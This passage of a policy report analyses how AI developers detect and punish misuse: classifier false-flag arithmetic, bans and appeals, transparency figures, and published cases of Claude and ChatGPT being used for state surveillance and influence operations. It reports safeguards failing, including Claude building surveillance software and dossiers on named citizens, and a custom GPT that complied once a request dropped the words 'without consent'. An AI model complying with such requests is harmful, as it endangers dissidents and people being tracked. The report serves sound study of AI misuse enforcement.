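|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Innocent sessions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All sessions | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

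Only 95 of the 10,094 flags, less than 1%, are real violations. The classifier is reasonably accurate, but there are so many innocent sessions that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the violations. If every session came from a different account and the developer suspended every flagged account, it would suspend about 105 innocent users for each guilty one. If staff checked the flags instead, at five minutes each, they would need about 840 hours.

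A second check removes many false flags. If another classifier with the same error rates reviewed the 10,094 flagged sessions, and its errors were independent of the first one's, it would flag about 90 violations and 100 innocent sessions, so nearly half the remaining flags would be real. In practice the improvement is probably smaller, because a session that misleads one model, such as a penetration tester's work that looks like an attack, tends to mislead the next.

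The developer could also flag only the most suspicious sessions. For about half the flags from a single check to be correct, it would have to cut the false-flag rate from 1% to about 0.01%, which would almost certainly cause it to miss more violations.

### Harmless steps in a long task

Suppose a man uses an AI agent to find out where his former girlfriend lives. Over one evening, the agent opens a running club's race results, finds a woman with her first name, looks up where the club meets, goes through a nearby café's public photos and plans a bus route. A classifier that checked each step separately would flag nothing, because each is ordinary on its own. One that checked the whole evening's record might detect that every step concerned the same woman, but it still couldn't determine whether she wanted him to find her.

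Checking every step separately also causes many more false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of steps, and its mistakes are independent, an innocent task of 200 steps has an 87% chance of at least one flag. Agents also read a lot of text that their users didn't write. An agent that sorts a lawyer's email may come across threats and stolen passwords unrelated to the lawyer's request.

The developer therefore must judge the whole task, which takes longer and costs more. The pattern may become clear only near the end, after the agent has found the address. If the man spreads the work over several accounts, the developer must first work out that they belong to the same person. Anthropic forbids using several accounts to avoid detection, but enforcing that rule requires the same work. If he splits the task between two companies' models, neither company has the full record.

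*How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check on OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, before they act. OpenAI presents its safeguards for dots as a way to protect users' information and keep important decisions in their hands, so the check may protect the user more than someone the user is tracking.

### Warnings, limits and bans

Under its previous policy, Anthropic could act if it learned of a violation. Since November 2026 it has only had to suspect one, a change that Rijo considers important for every customer. The base-rate example suggests why. A company that has to learn of a violation must, at least on paper, investigate a flag before acting, whereas one that needs only a suspicion could argue that the flag is enough. But a developer rarely knows a user's purpose for certain, so Anthropic may have promised more than it could deliver under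 the old wording. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access where it "reasonably" believes this necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else, while Anthropic's sentence doesn't include the word "reasonably".

The new text also adds warnings and limits to Anthropic's list of penalties, which already included throttling (slowing down a user's access), suspension and termination. Milder penalties make sense for a company that acts on suspicion, since a mistaken warning does the user little harm. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) had already listed warnings among its enforcement actions, so this part of the change mostly reflects existing practice.

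Anthropic warns customers who build on Claude based on how much violating traffic comes from their whole account, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. It doesn't state the thresholds there, but if they are shares of traffic, one stalker among a deployer's million users would not trigger a warning. Anthropic can also put an entire organisation on hold for unusual activity, including members whose own accounts are in good standing.

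OpenAI can warn users, limit or end their access, and stop them from sharing particular content. It weighs the law, how serious the violation is and whether the user has done it before. When it bans someone for planning violence, it may also ban the person's other accounts and try to block new ones.

Anthropic's November policy names a programme that gives security testers adjusted safeguards and another for people in the life sciences, but none for journalists or others whose work resembles surveillance. Anthropic's exemption for journalism may cover an investigative reporter's work, but she has no obvious way to establish this before a classifier flags her.

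Users whom Anthropic has banned can appeal by logging in and filling out a form. OpenAI takes appeals by email or through its support service. It "may" tell users why it acted against them, and it may also penalise people who misuse the complaints process. Klyman reports that in 2023 only two of ten leading developers gave users any justification when they enforced their policies. An innocent user who isn't given a reason has to guess what to explain in an appeal. No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost their accounts, complains that ordinary users get only "a form and silence".

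### Reports to the authorities

OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Staff first investigate in more depth, consulting mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. A conversation can meet the threshold even if the user hasn't named a target, a method and a time.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say which countries were involved or how many referrals led to arrests. OpenAI says the referrals help disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports in support. One is about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son. He spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that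 OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

The other report concerns a cyberstalking case in Florida, so referrals can include people who use AI to stalk someone. But the test for referral is a risk of harm, and a man who quietly monitors a woman's accounts would rarely meet it. For most surveillance, OpenAI is likely to do no more than close the account.

### Published figures

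Anthropic publishes its totals every six months. The table begins with the figures in *Platform Security*. Later figures come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and its January and July 2026 editions. No AI Lockout quotes the number of appeals for late 2025 from Anthropic's page.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
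| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but misuse of Claude may not have risen as much. The total includes bans for breaking Anthropic's usage policy, breaking its terms of service, and using Claude from an unsupported country. Anthropic doesn't explain the increase or say how many accounts it checked. A wave of automated sign-ups could account for much of the increase.

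Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, equal to about 11% of the number of appeals. The share was about 4% in the second half of 2024 and about 3% in the second half of 2025. Either Anthropic made more mistakes in 2026, or it became more willing to correct them, or more people with a good case appealed.

None of these percentages is an error rate. If 11% of all 11.4 million bans had been mistakes, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The true number is probably much lower, because innocent people have more reason to appeal than spammers do. But some innocent people never appeal, and Anthropic may have wrongly rejected some appeals. The figures also leave out violations that Anthropic missed, which matter more to someone a Claude user is tracking.

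The total number of bans is not broken down by rule, so it is unclear how many were for surveillance. Such a breakdown is clearly possible, because Anthropic publishes separate figures for child safety. In the first half of 2026 it made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases. Of these, 12,614 came from matches with known images and 2,018 from a classifier that detects new ones. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for the same period. Neither company publishes comparable figures for manipulation, unreviewed decisions or unauthorised access.

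OpenAI's page also lists the number of government requests for user data, but not the number of banned accounts, appeals or reversals. The company plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027. It has promised "relevant data" without saying which, and the emphasis is on violence.

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions for the transparency index, and the average score was about 41. Five of the questions concern acceptable-use policies: who may use the model, what they may use it for, how the developer enforces the policy, how often it does so, and how the rules differ between regions. The average on these five was 69%. Anthropic scored 100%, Google 80%, OpenAI 60% and Meta 40%.

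The 69% overstates how open enforcement is. All 13 companies got the two points for stating who may use their models and for what, so 40% is effectively the minimum. Meta got no points for its enforcement process or its statistics. OpenAI got one of the three remaining points, so it missed the point for process, statistics or both. Anthropic got full marks, but the index requires little, since a developer can earn the point for statistics without breaking them down by rule. Wan and colleagues also dropped earlier questions about whether developers justify their decisions and allow appeals.

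The scores date from 2025, and companies may have disclosed more since. Disclosure has improved somewhat since 2023, when only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies. However, fewer companies now agree to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Anthropic did not, so the researchers compiled its answers from public information.

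The law has not forced developers to do much more. As Klyman noted in 2024, the EU AI Act makes developers disclose their acceptable-use policies to regulators and to companies that build on their models, but doesn't make them enforce those policies. China's rules on generative AI do require providers to act against illegal use, for example by warning or suspending users.

### Monitoring users to stop surveillance

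Klyman also warns that strict enforcement may require a developer to watch its users closely, which can violate their privacy if data protection is poor, and may lead it to refuse harmless requests more often. The privacy objection is especially strong for rules against surveillance. Anthropic, for example, forbids customers to monitor people's communications without consent, and it monitors customers' communications with Claude to detect violations.

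Developers reply that they limit what their staff can see. At OpenAI, software screens activity first, and people review an account or conversation after it has been flagged. These reviewers have limited access, work in secure systems and must keep what they see confidential. Developers can also point out that users have agreed to the terms, unlike a woman whose address a user is trying to find, who has not consented to anything.

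That last argument seems largely right. A user can choose another product or run an open-weight model on her own computer, but the target of a search has no such choice. The rule can protect the target only if someone looks at the traffic. But the user's consent is often weak, since few people read the terms.

Limits on access address the fear of curious employees well, but they do less about mistaken flags. In the illustrative example, 9,999 of the 10,094 sessions that staff would open belong to people who did nothing wrong. Limits on access also don't stop governments from obtaining data, because a developer may have to hand over whatever it stores for enforcement. OpenAI reports 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, not counting 28 emergency requests.

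Agents weaken the argument from consent further. When an agent works through its user's inbox, the session includes messages from friends, patients or clients who never accepted OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms. If a classifier flags that session, a reviewer may read their messages too.

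## Published cases of surveillance and covert influence

Anthropic and OpenAI publish threat reports that describe some of the operations they have stopped. The fullest account of surveillance is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Nearly all the people behind its surveillance cases worked for governments or seem to have sold to them. Anthropic concluded that everyone behind these cases had broken its usage policy, which bans surveillance and profiling without consent.

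### A phone surveillance system in Mali

A consultant who probably lives in Bamako, Mali's capital, used a single Claude subscription to build a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service. The system, Lakana 360, collects call records, text messages and voice calls from all three of Mali's mobile networks, which have about 25 million SIM cards between them. According to Anthropic, it can recognise people by voice when they switch SIM cards, flag those who use encryption, infer secret meetings and match people against the national biometric register.

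Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain surveillance records, but Lakana 360 writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters, without requiring proof of legal authority. Its dossier-writing component originally required a warrant, but that requirement is now off by default at the operator's request. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists, so a dossier can put its subject in danger.

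Claude designed and programmed the software, but a language model on the customer's own computers, not Claude, processes the calls and writes the dossiers. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended the design work on Claude, but it acknowledges that the ban had no effect on the deployed system. Losing Claude may make Lakana 360 harder to repair or extend, but it does not protect people whose calls the system already collects.

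It is unclear how many people the platform monitors. Anthropic writes in one place that it monitors 25 million SIM cards and in another that it can monitor them. Anthropic saw the engineering but not the finished system at work, so the figure may describe what the consultant designed the platform to handle.

### Two security units in Iran

Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two Iranian units, which it links with high confidence to paramilitary and domestic security bodies. One unit had seven departments, as well as offices across the provinces, and claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. It also had Claude build a web interface for Arman, a case-management system that both units added information to. Each person's file in Arman has a tab labelled "action" and contains their national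 ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts.

The other unit, in the city of Qom, used Claude to do its engineering work. Its main product was a Firefox extension disguised as a prayer-times tool, which a member of the unit used to harvest people's identities in bulk from major social networks. Claude also helped the unit build a fake web page for collecting national ID numbers and software that identifies the person behind a phone number or an anonymous messenger account.

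Anthropic reports that Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but that its safeguards let through many of the requests for surveillance software. Some of this is understandable, because an honest programmer may also want a web page that displays database records, and the code is much the same whether the records describe customers or dissidents. Allowing a request for a fake page that asks for national ID numbers is harder to excuse. Claude didn't refuse all the profiling either, since the unit got its list of 39 accounts.

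Anthropic closed the accounts under its rules on surveillance and misinformation and its ban on using Claude from unsupported countries. The country rule is the easiest to apply because it doesn't depend on the user's purpose. Closing the accounts stopped the units from using Claude for programming, but it didn't remove the extension, which was already in use.

### Police and state security offices in China

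Anthropic also banned a group of accounts that it links to local police and state security offices in China. The account users used Claude for what Chinese officials call "stability maintenance", which means suppressing unrest and dissent.

A city's cyber police unit used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to extract information through a browser, query a government surveillance database and send supervisors daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. The accounts it followed included that of Li Ying, known as Teacher Li, a dissident abroad who publishes protest footage and censored news from China. A police academy student had Claude write guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". Control could mean stopping them from petitioning the government, summoning them for coercive interviews or closely monitoring their movements and communications.

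In the third case, a state security bureau ran an automated process that produced daily briefings on dissidents and human rights groups abroad. The bureau asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Anthropic treats such requests as the most serious in the group because they resemble scouting ahead of an operation. The bureau then wrote a manual so that colleagues could use the same method.

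Claude at first refused to produce a weekly report for the student, but later wrote the guidance on the ten citizens. In another of the three cases, it complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Anthropic admits that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" and is using the cases to train its models. These failures look worse than the ones in Iran because the document's purpose is obvious: it lists named citizens for the police to control, which isn't ordinary programming.

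The ban must have interrupted the briefings, because Claude had been producing them every day. But the bureau still has its manual and templates, and it could probably use them with another model.

### Surveillance cases from OpenAI

OpenAI's 2026 reports contain less about surveillance, and most of it concerns paperwork. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a ChatGPT account linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and it refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to edit a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

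The user also had ChatGPT edit reports on a much larger programme for harassing dissidents in China and abroad. According to the reports, 300 people in one province worked on the programme, and teams used open-weight models on their own machines for tasks such as monitoring and profiling. The operators spread a fake obituary of one living dissident and posed as American immigration officials to intimidate another.

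A programme that size hardly needed ChatGPT. OpenAI's ban took away little more than an editing tool, and OpenAI could no longer see what the programme was doing. This is a real drawback of banning a user when the company learns much more from the requests than the user gains from the answers. However, leaving such an account open would be hard to defend, because OpenAI would knowingly be helping people who persecute dissidents.

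OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes a request to outline a system that would scrape posts by "key persons", store them and send out alerts. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but didn't suggest how to collect it. The value of this partial refusal is debatable, since a surveillance system also needs storage. The people behind the request used the vocabulary of China's public security system, but OpenAI couldn't establish which institution they worked for.

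Neither report has a case like Lakana 360, where the model did most of the engineering. The reports don't show whether this is because people who build surveillance systems prefer Claude, or because Anthropic looks harder for them or publishes more of what it finds.

### A network of fake newspapers and a fake think tank

Both companies rate influence operations from one to six on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation's content spreads across platforms and audiences but not whether it changes anyone's mind.

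Anthropic traced one operation to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The agency used Claude to write articles, and to rewrite real journalists' stories with a political slant, for about 70 websites that posed as independent local news outlets. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under invented reporters' names. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles. The agency sometimes rewrote one story in opposite political directions for different audiences, so Anthropic believes it worked for paying clients.

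Anthropic's policy already banned such networks at the time. Anthropic couldn't identify the clients but suspects some had a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. It describes a "heavy focus" on Congo, though only 318 of the articles, less than 4%, were about the country. Better evidence is that the Congo page was the most popular in the network and most of its early fake followers had ties to the country.

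Anthropic banned the account and the agency, and published a sample of the fake sites so that other companies could act. It rated the operation Category Two because the content hardly spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts. Anthropic says it stopped the operation early, before it could build a real audience. But the sites were already publishing near-identical articles within minutes of each other on 11 September 2025, and the ban came in December at the earliest. The operation had at least two and a half months to find readers and mostly failed, which suggests that the ban prevented less than Anthropic implies.

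OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published on 25 August, describes a fake think tank called the International Burke Institute. The institute claimed to be a community of experts in Israel that included Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, and it published an index of countries' "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles that the site attributed to its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One, on migration, carried the name and photo of an Australian professor of food chemistry. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* confirms part of this account, reporting that the institute listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it.

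People in Russia used ChatGPT for posts and replies that promoted the institute on social media, for German-language posts against Ukraine and the EU, and for the logos of a dozen Telegram channels. ChatGPT wrote none of the articles. This use falls under OpenAI's ban on manipulating or deceiving people, although in its account OpenAI mentions only the rule against access from Russia. The posts got few views, but the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI puts the campaign at the lower end of Category Three.

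OpenAI banned the accounts, but the institute's website didn't depend on them and was apparently still online a week later. Publishing the findings probably did more damage than the ban, since a fake think tank is of little use once people know it's fake. OpenAI couldn't determine how the people in Russia were connected to a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences.

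Later operations had more success. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from 8 October, covers a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one aimed at news sites. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Russians ran a fake research centre and recruited local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. They used ChatGPT to help with fake leaked documents, and some of the resulting false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. The Iranians invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications.

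*OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI rated these two campaigns 4 and 5, the first it considers high-impact. In both, the operators reached people through real employees or real publications. Anthropic similarly found that operations had the most genuine reach when state media distributed the content. In its example from the Central African Republic, which reached Category Four, a Russian speaker used Claude to supply a radio station with propaganda.

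OpenAI's February report describes a Russian user who had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, six of which appeared on different X accounts. The most successful got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least successful got 57 views on an account with 827. The same model wrote both tweets from the same prompt, so the size of the existing audience probably explains most of the difference. Cutting off access to the model does little to reduce an operation's audience, which only social media companies and publishers can take away.

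### Building tools and analysing people

The Malian consultant mainly used Claude to build a tool, while the Chinese offices and the operators in four other surveillance cases that Anthropic describes mainly used it to analyse people.

| Who, according to Anthropic | Targets | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, a commercial intelligence vendor, or someone acting for it | Social media users in Iran and the Gulf | Sorted people by location, social group and politics; wrote posts for fake personas |
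| A contractor for Chinese state security (low confidence) | Uyghurs in Syria | Profiled possible informants; drafted and translated messages to recruit them |
| An intelligence unit for religious affairs in China | Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | Wrote dossiers that included scandals and other sources of leverage |
| A contractor for Chinese government clients (medium confidence) | Dissidents, activists and foreign media | Scored 15 to 30 or more articles a day for political sensitivity; wrote briefings |

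The table shows that Claude does not reliably refuse to analyse people, although the Iranian case might suggest that it fails only on requests involving tools. In the Syrian case, Claude declined several of the worst requests, including covert interrogation, but still helped to identify people with money troubles or separated families who might be open to recruitment.

A ban is more effective against someone who uses Claude to analyse people than against someone who uses it to build a tool. Analysing people means sending Claude new material every day, so Anthropic can see the targets' names and a ban stops the work at once. A tool may be finished by the time Anthropic notices. S2T's platform was an exception, because Anthropic found it while it was still a pilot and saw no evidence that the vendor had used the later stages on real targets. For surveillance software, a ban a month earlier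 could achieve more than a much stricter ban after release.

Even banning analysis may only delay it. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic has seen actors switch to open-source models when its safeguards or enforcement became too much trouble. None of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models, so a replacement wouldn't need to match the best ones. Still, switching takes time and may give worse results, and some of these users evidently preferred Claude though they could have downloaded a Chinese model.

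Anthropic also stresses how few people the operations needed. One consultant did most of the engineering for a national surveillance system, and the contractor who tried to recruit informants in Syria spoke no Arabic. The Chinese religious affairs unit, which once had many teams of analysts, is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. If this account is right, a government's surveillance is no longer limited by how many trained staff it has to watch the people it is worried about. A smaller staff also means fewer people who might object or talk to a journalist.

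Anthropic doesn't compare these savings with a similar operation without AI, and some of OpenAI's evidence casts doubt on them. The Chinese harassment programme used AI and still claimed to have 300 staff in one province. OpenAI wrote that the October campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" (quoted by Antoniuk). Both companies may be right, because a model can write software and sort posts almost alone, while harassing a dissident's family or placing articles under a false name still takes people.

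### How far to trust the reports

Anthropic says its published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. They therefore show what people can do with Claude, but are almost no help in estimating how often they do it. The 16 Iranian accounts are a tiny fraction of the millions that Anthropic bans each year.

None of Anthropic's surveillance cases involves a stalker, a landlord or an employer. Such people may well outnumber intelligence services among those who break the surveillance rules, but they are harder to detect. Read alone, the threat reports could easily give the impression that only foreign governments use AI for surveillance.

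The companies also make the attributions themselves, from conversations that outsiders can't read. Some of the evidence is what users wrote about themselves, which may be exaggerated or false. In one Chinese case, for example, a user claimed to be an information security officer for the state. Anthropic gives its level of confidence in several cases, and the differences matter. Its "low confidence" in the Syrian case means that the supposed contractor may not have been one.

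Developers see little of what happens outside their own products. Anthropic writes that it loses sight of an influence operation once the operation goes live, and then relies on other companies' data and public reporting. It traced a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia to a company in Istanbul. The platform's dashboards recorded millions of views and likes, but Anthropic couldn't verify them, and a company that sells fake popularity has a reason to exaggerate. OpenAI says it could "neither prove nor disprove" the Chinese programme's claims in full. It did find the campaign's unusual hashtag on several sites, along with YouTube videos that had at most four views.

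## Customers, resellers and products built on the models

Anthropic could ban the consultant who built Mali's surveillance system because the consultant had a Claude account. When someone uses a model through another company's product, the model's developer often has no account for that person to close.

Suppose a recruiter uses a software firm's hiring assistant, which runs on Claude, to follow her former partner's posts as if he were a job candidate. If she did this in Anthropic's own app, Anthropic could connect the conversation with her earlier ones and ban her. Through the hiring assistant, her requests reach Anthropic under the firm's account, mixed with those of thousands of other recruiters. The firm also tells Claude that it is helping to vet candidates, so her requests look more innocent than they would on their own. If Anthropic notices anyway, it can ask the firm to act, or it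 can suspend the firm, which would also cut off the honest recruiters.

The rules weaken with distance because the developer knows less about each user and its penalties become blunter.

### What the developer can see

Deployers usually connect to a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model. The table compares the API with other means of access.

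| Channel | What the developer can see | Who else can detect a violation | Who can cut the user off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app | Conversations, account details and past behaviour | Hardly anyone | The developer |
| API | Requests and answers, usually without the end user's name | The deployer | The deployer; the developer can suspend the deployer |
| API with zero data retention | Each request while the model processes it | The deployer, if it keeps records | Same as for the API |
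| Cloud platform or other intermediary | Whatever the contract allows, sometimes only volumes and alerts | The intermediary and the deployer | Either of them; the developer can suspend the deployer |
| Open-weight model run elsewhere | Nothing | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model |

A deployer can tag each API request with an anonymous code for the end user, so that the developer can link one person's requests without learning her name. Without these codes, the developer cannot tell whether ten suspicious requests came from one recruiter or from ten.

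Under zero data retention, the developer's safeguard classifier can check a request for misuse as it passes through, but staff can't go back to the request a month later when a victim complains. The software firm may have kept its own records, but it could lose access to the model if it shares them.

On a cloud platform, the developer may not see the requests. Under a version of its terms for Amazon Bedrock in circulation by January 2025, Anthropic received usage data from AWS but not customers' inputs and outputs. That data could include how much a customer used Claude, or a report that someone had submitted harmful content. In its March 2024 terms for Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) gave only the volume of use as an example. A sudden jump in volume can reveal a spam operation, but not one recruiter following one man. AWS now refers Bedrock customers to Anthropic's general commercial terms,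 which don't contain the exclusion for inputs and outputs, so it is unclear how much Anthropic sees today.

Buying through another company doesn't change the rules themselves. For example, Anthropic applies the same usage policy to customers who get Claude from a public-sector reseller and to those customers' users.

The developer of an open-weight model can enforce use restrictions only through the licence. Meta's Llama licence incorporates an acceptable-use policy, and if someone breaks that policy, Meta can terminate their licence, which obliges them to delete the model. But Meta would first have to learn of the breach, probably from a victim, a former employee or a journalist, and it can't check whether the person deleted the model. Other developers release models under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, neither of which restricts what people use the model for.

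Many people who use open-weight models don't run them on their own machines. A company that rents out access to a Qwen model on its servers can see the traffic and ban users, much as a developer could. But the host chooses whether to do so, and a customer it bans can go to another host or download the model.

### What customers promise

Anthropic and OpenAI both make customers responsible for their users, but they word the duty differently. Anthropic requires customers and their users to follow its policy, so a customer is in breach if a user breaks it, even if the customer tried to prevent this. OpenAI requires customers not to "permit" violations. The software firm could argue that it never permitted the recruiter's search, but OpenAI still holds it responsible for its users.

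The duty can extend beyond a customer's own users. Under an agreement from xAI (2025), which then sold Grok, if a customer's end users built the service into their own products, the customer was also responsible for the users of those products. A software firm could therefore be responsible for people it has no contract with and no way to identify.

**Indemnity.** Anthropic's terms normally cap each side's liability at the fees paid over the previous 12 months, but the cap doesn't apply to a customer's duty to cover third parties' claims over violations. If the software firm paid Anthropic $40,000 last year and the recruiter's former partner sued Anthropic, the firm could owe far more than $40,000. It would owe less, or nothing, to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's own misconduct. OpenAI's earlier business terms made customers cover any third-party claim related to their applications,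 even if nobody had broken a rule.

These clauses probably matter little for covert surveillance, although they look severe. The former partner would have to discover the search, trace it to the hiring assistant, find out that the assistant runs on Claude and then decide that Anthropic is worth suing.

**Suspension and termination.** Anthropic can suspend a customer if it "reasonably believes or determines" that the customer or any user is breaking the policy. This test is somewhat stricter than the one in its usage policy, which requires only suspicion. Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to notify the customer in writing and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem, but it owes nothing for lost business. To terminate the contract for a material breach, Anthropic must give 30 days' notice, and the customer can prevent termination by fixing the breach in that time. Anthropic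 can also end the contract without giving a reason, again with 30 days' notice.

OpenAI's earlier terms allowed suspension for "repeated or material violations" of its policies, as well as to prevent harm. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automated summary of the agreement dated 1 January 2026, lists any violation of the agreement or policies as a ground for suspension. If the summary is accurate, the terms now allow suspension for a single minor breach.

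In practice, a developer is unlikely to suspend a large customer because one recruiter broke the rules. Suspension is a more credible threat against a small company whose whole product breaks them.

The contracts also give deployers a reason not to search their logs for misuse, because a search may create evidence that they have breached their agreements. If they never search, they will probably not hear about a breach. Outsiders can't easily report misuse to the developer instead. Anthropic requires consumer-facing chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but the deployer doesn't have to name Claude or Anthropic, so someone whom a chatbot has manipulated may not know which developer to complain to.

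### Approving applications, then intermediaries

OpenAI once tried to check products before anyone could use them. In early 2021 its rules were called "Use case guidelines", according to the changelog it publishes with its usage policies. They listed some uses that it almost always approved and others that it disallowed. In February 2021 OpenAI clarified that it did not allow tweet or Instagram generators.

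In March 2022 OpenAI reorganised the rules around a process it called App Review. From 25 October, companies that complied with its policies no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application. On 9 November, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI dropped registration and switched to monitoring.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the system that replaced registration combined classifiers, human reviewers and penalties ranging from warnings to bans. OpenAI also investigated anomalies in API traffic to find new kinds of abuse.

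Approval before launch and monitoring afterwards catch different problems. A reviewer who examines a hiring assistant before launch can notice that it scores applicants by personality, which is a flaw in the product. She can't foresee that one recruiter will use it on a former partner, but monitoring might catch that. The change in 2022 made sense for misuse by end users, but it gave up a fairly good way to stop deployers whose products break the rules by design. It was probably unavoidable, because reviewing each product would have been very slow once many companies were building on the models.

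OpenAI still uses automated and human review to check each custom GPT before it is published in the GPT Store. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that users configure with instructions, files and links to outside services. OpenAI has similar control over apps that run inside its services. It forbids them to deceive users or contain surveillance code, and it can remove any app at any time for any reason.

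Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has also required approval for services that give others direct access to its models. *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company gives model routers and AI gateways as examples. A router forwards each request to a suitable model, often choosing among models from different developers. Approved services must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, deal with problems and enforce the rules consistently.

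The new rule makes routers police their own customers because OpenAI can't monitor those customers well itself. If a router sends requests from 500 companies through one OpenAI account, OpenAI can't tell which company sent a bad request, though the router can. Suspending the account would cut off all 500 companies.

The rule has precedents. OpenAI's earlier business terms barred customers from reselling access to their accounts and from buying or selling API keys, the codes that identify a paying account. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid resale without approval, and its usage policy forbids services that pass requests through consumer subscriptions.

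Ordinary applications need no approval, but some products are hard to classify as either an application or a router. Many apps are little more than a chat window with a short instruction attached, and a router's operator could add a minor feature and call the product an application. OpenAI's usage policies don't define "directly access", so the company will have to decide such cases one by one, much as it did in 2021.

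### What audits found

In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested whether custom GPTs followed OpenAI's rules. Their software searched the GPT Store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacker" and "homework" and found 821 GPTs in under 25 minutes. It could test 782 of them. GPT-4o used each GPT's description to write five direct requests for it, then judged the answers. A GPT failed if even one answer broke the rules. GPT-4o's judgements of 40 test answers were 97.5% accurate when compared with a person's.

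Of the 782 GPTs, 459 (58.7%) failed. The failure rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones, which the researchers tested against OpenAI's rule on other people's privacy. The overall rate depends heavily on how many GPTs of each kind the search found, and it doesn't apply to the GPT Store as a whole. The 98.0% rate concerns a rule on romantic companionship, which OpenAI's current usage policies no longer mention.

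The 7.4% probably understates the privacy problem. One example of a direct request was for steps to build a tool that monitors someone "without their consent", a phrase that a real stalker would leave out. Rodriguez and colleagues describe one GPT that gave practical guidance on monitoring tools, refused when the request mentioned a lack of consent, and complied again when that mention was removed.

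Rodriguez and colleagues also sent 688 of the sets of requests to ordinary ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4 without any customisation. Of the custom GPTs tested with these sets, 382 had failed, and ordinary ChatGPT failed on the same requests in 348 of those cases (91%). They conclude that most violations come from the underlying model, which makes it hard for people who build on it to comply.

This argument is convincing for homework. A GPT meant for summarising documents wrote a whole university essay because ChatGPT would have done so too. The argument is less convincing for romance, because OpenAI's rule banned GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship". Ordinary ChatGPT doesn't break that rule by playing along with one affectionate request. Somebody who publishes a virtual girlfriend does, because even though the model supplied the words, they chose the GPT's purpose.

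Rodriguez and colleagues sent their evidence to OpenAI, which replied after five days and asked them to report each GPT through a public form. They considered this unfeasible. Two weeks later, seven of the GPTs they had reported were gone. The whole audit cost $10.06 in model fees, just over a cent per GPT. OpenAI could have afforded to run such a test on every GPT before publication, so cost doesn't explain why so many were still available.

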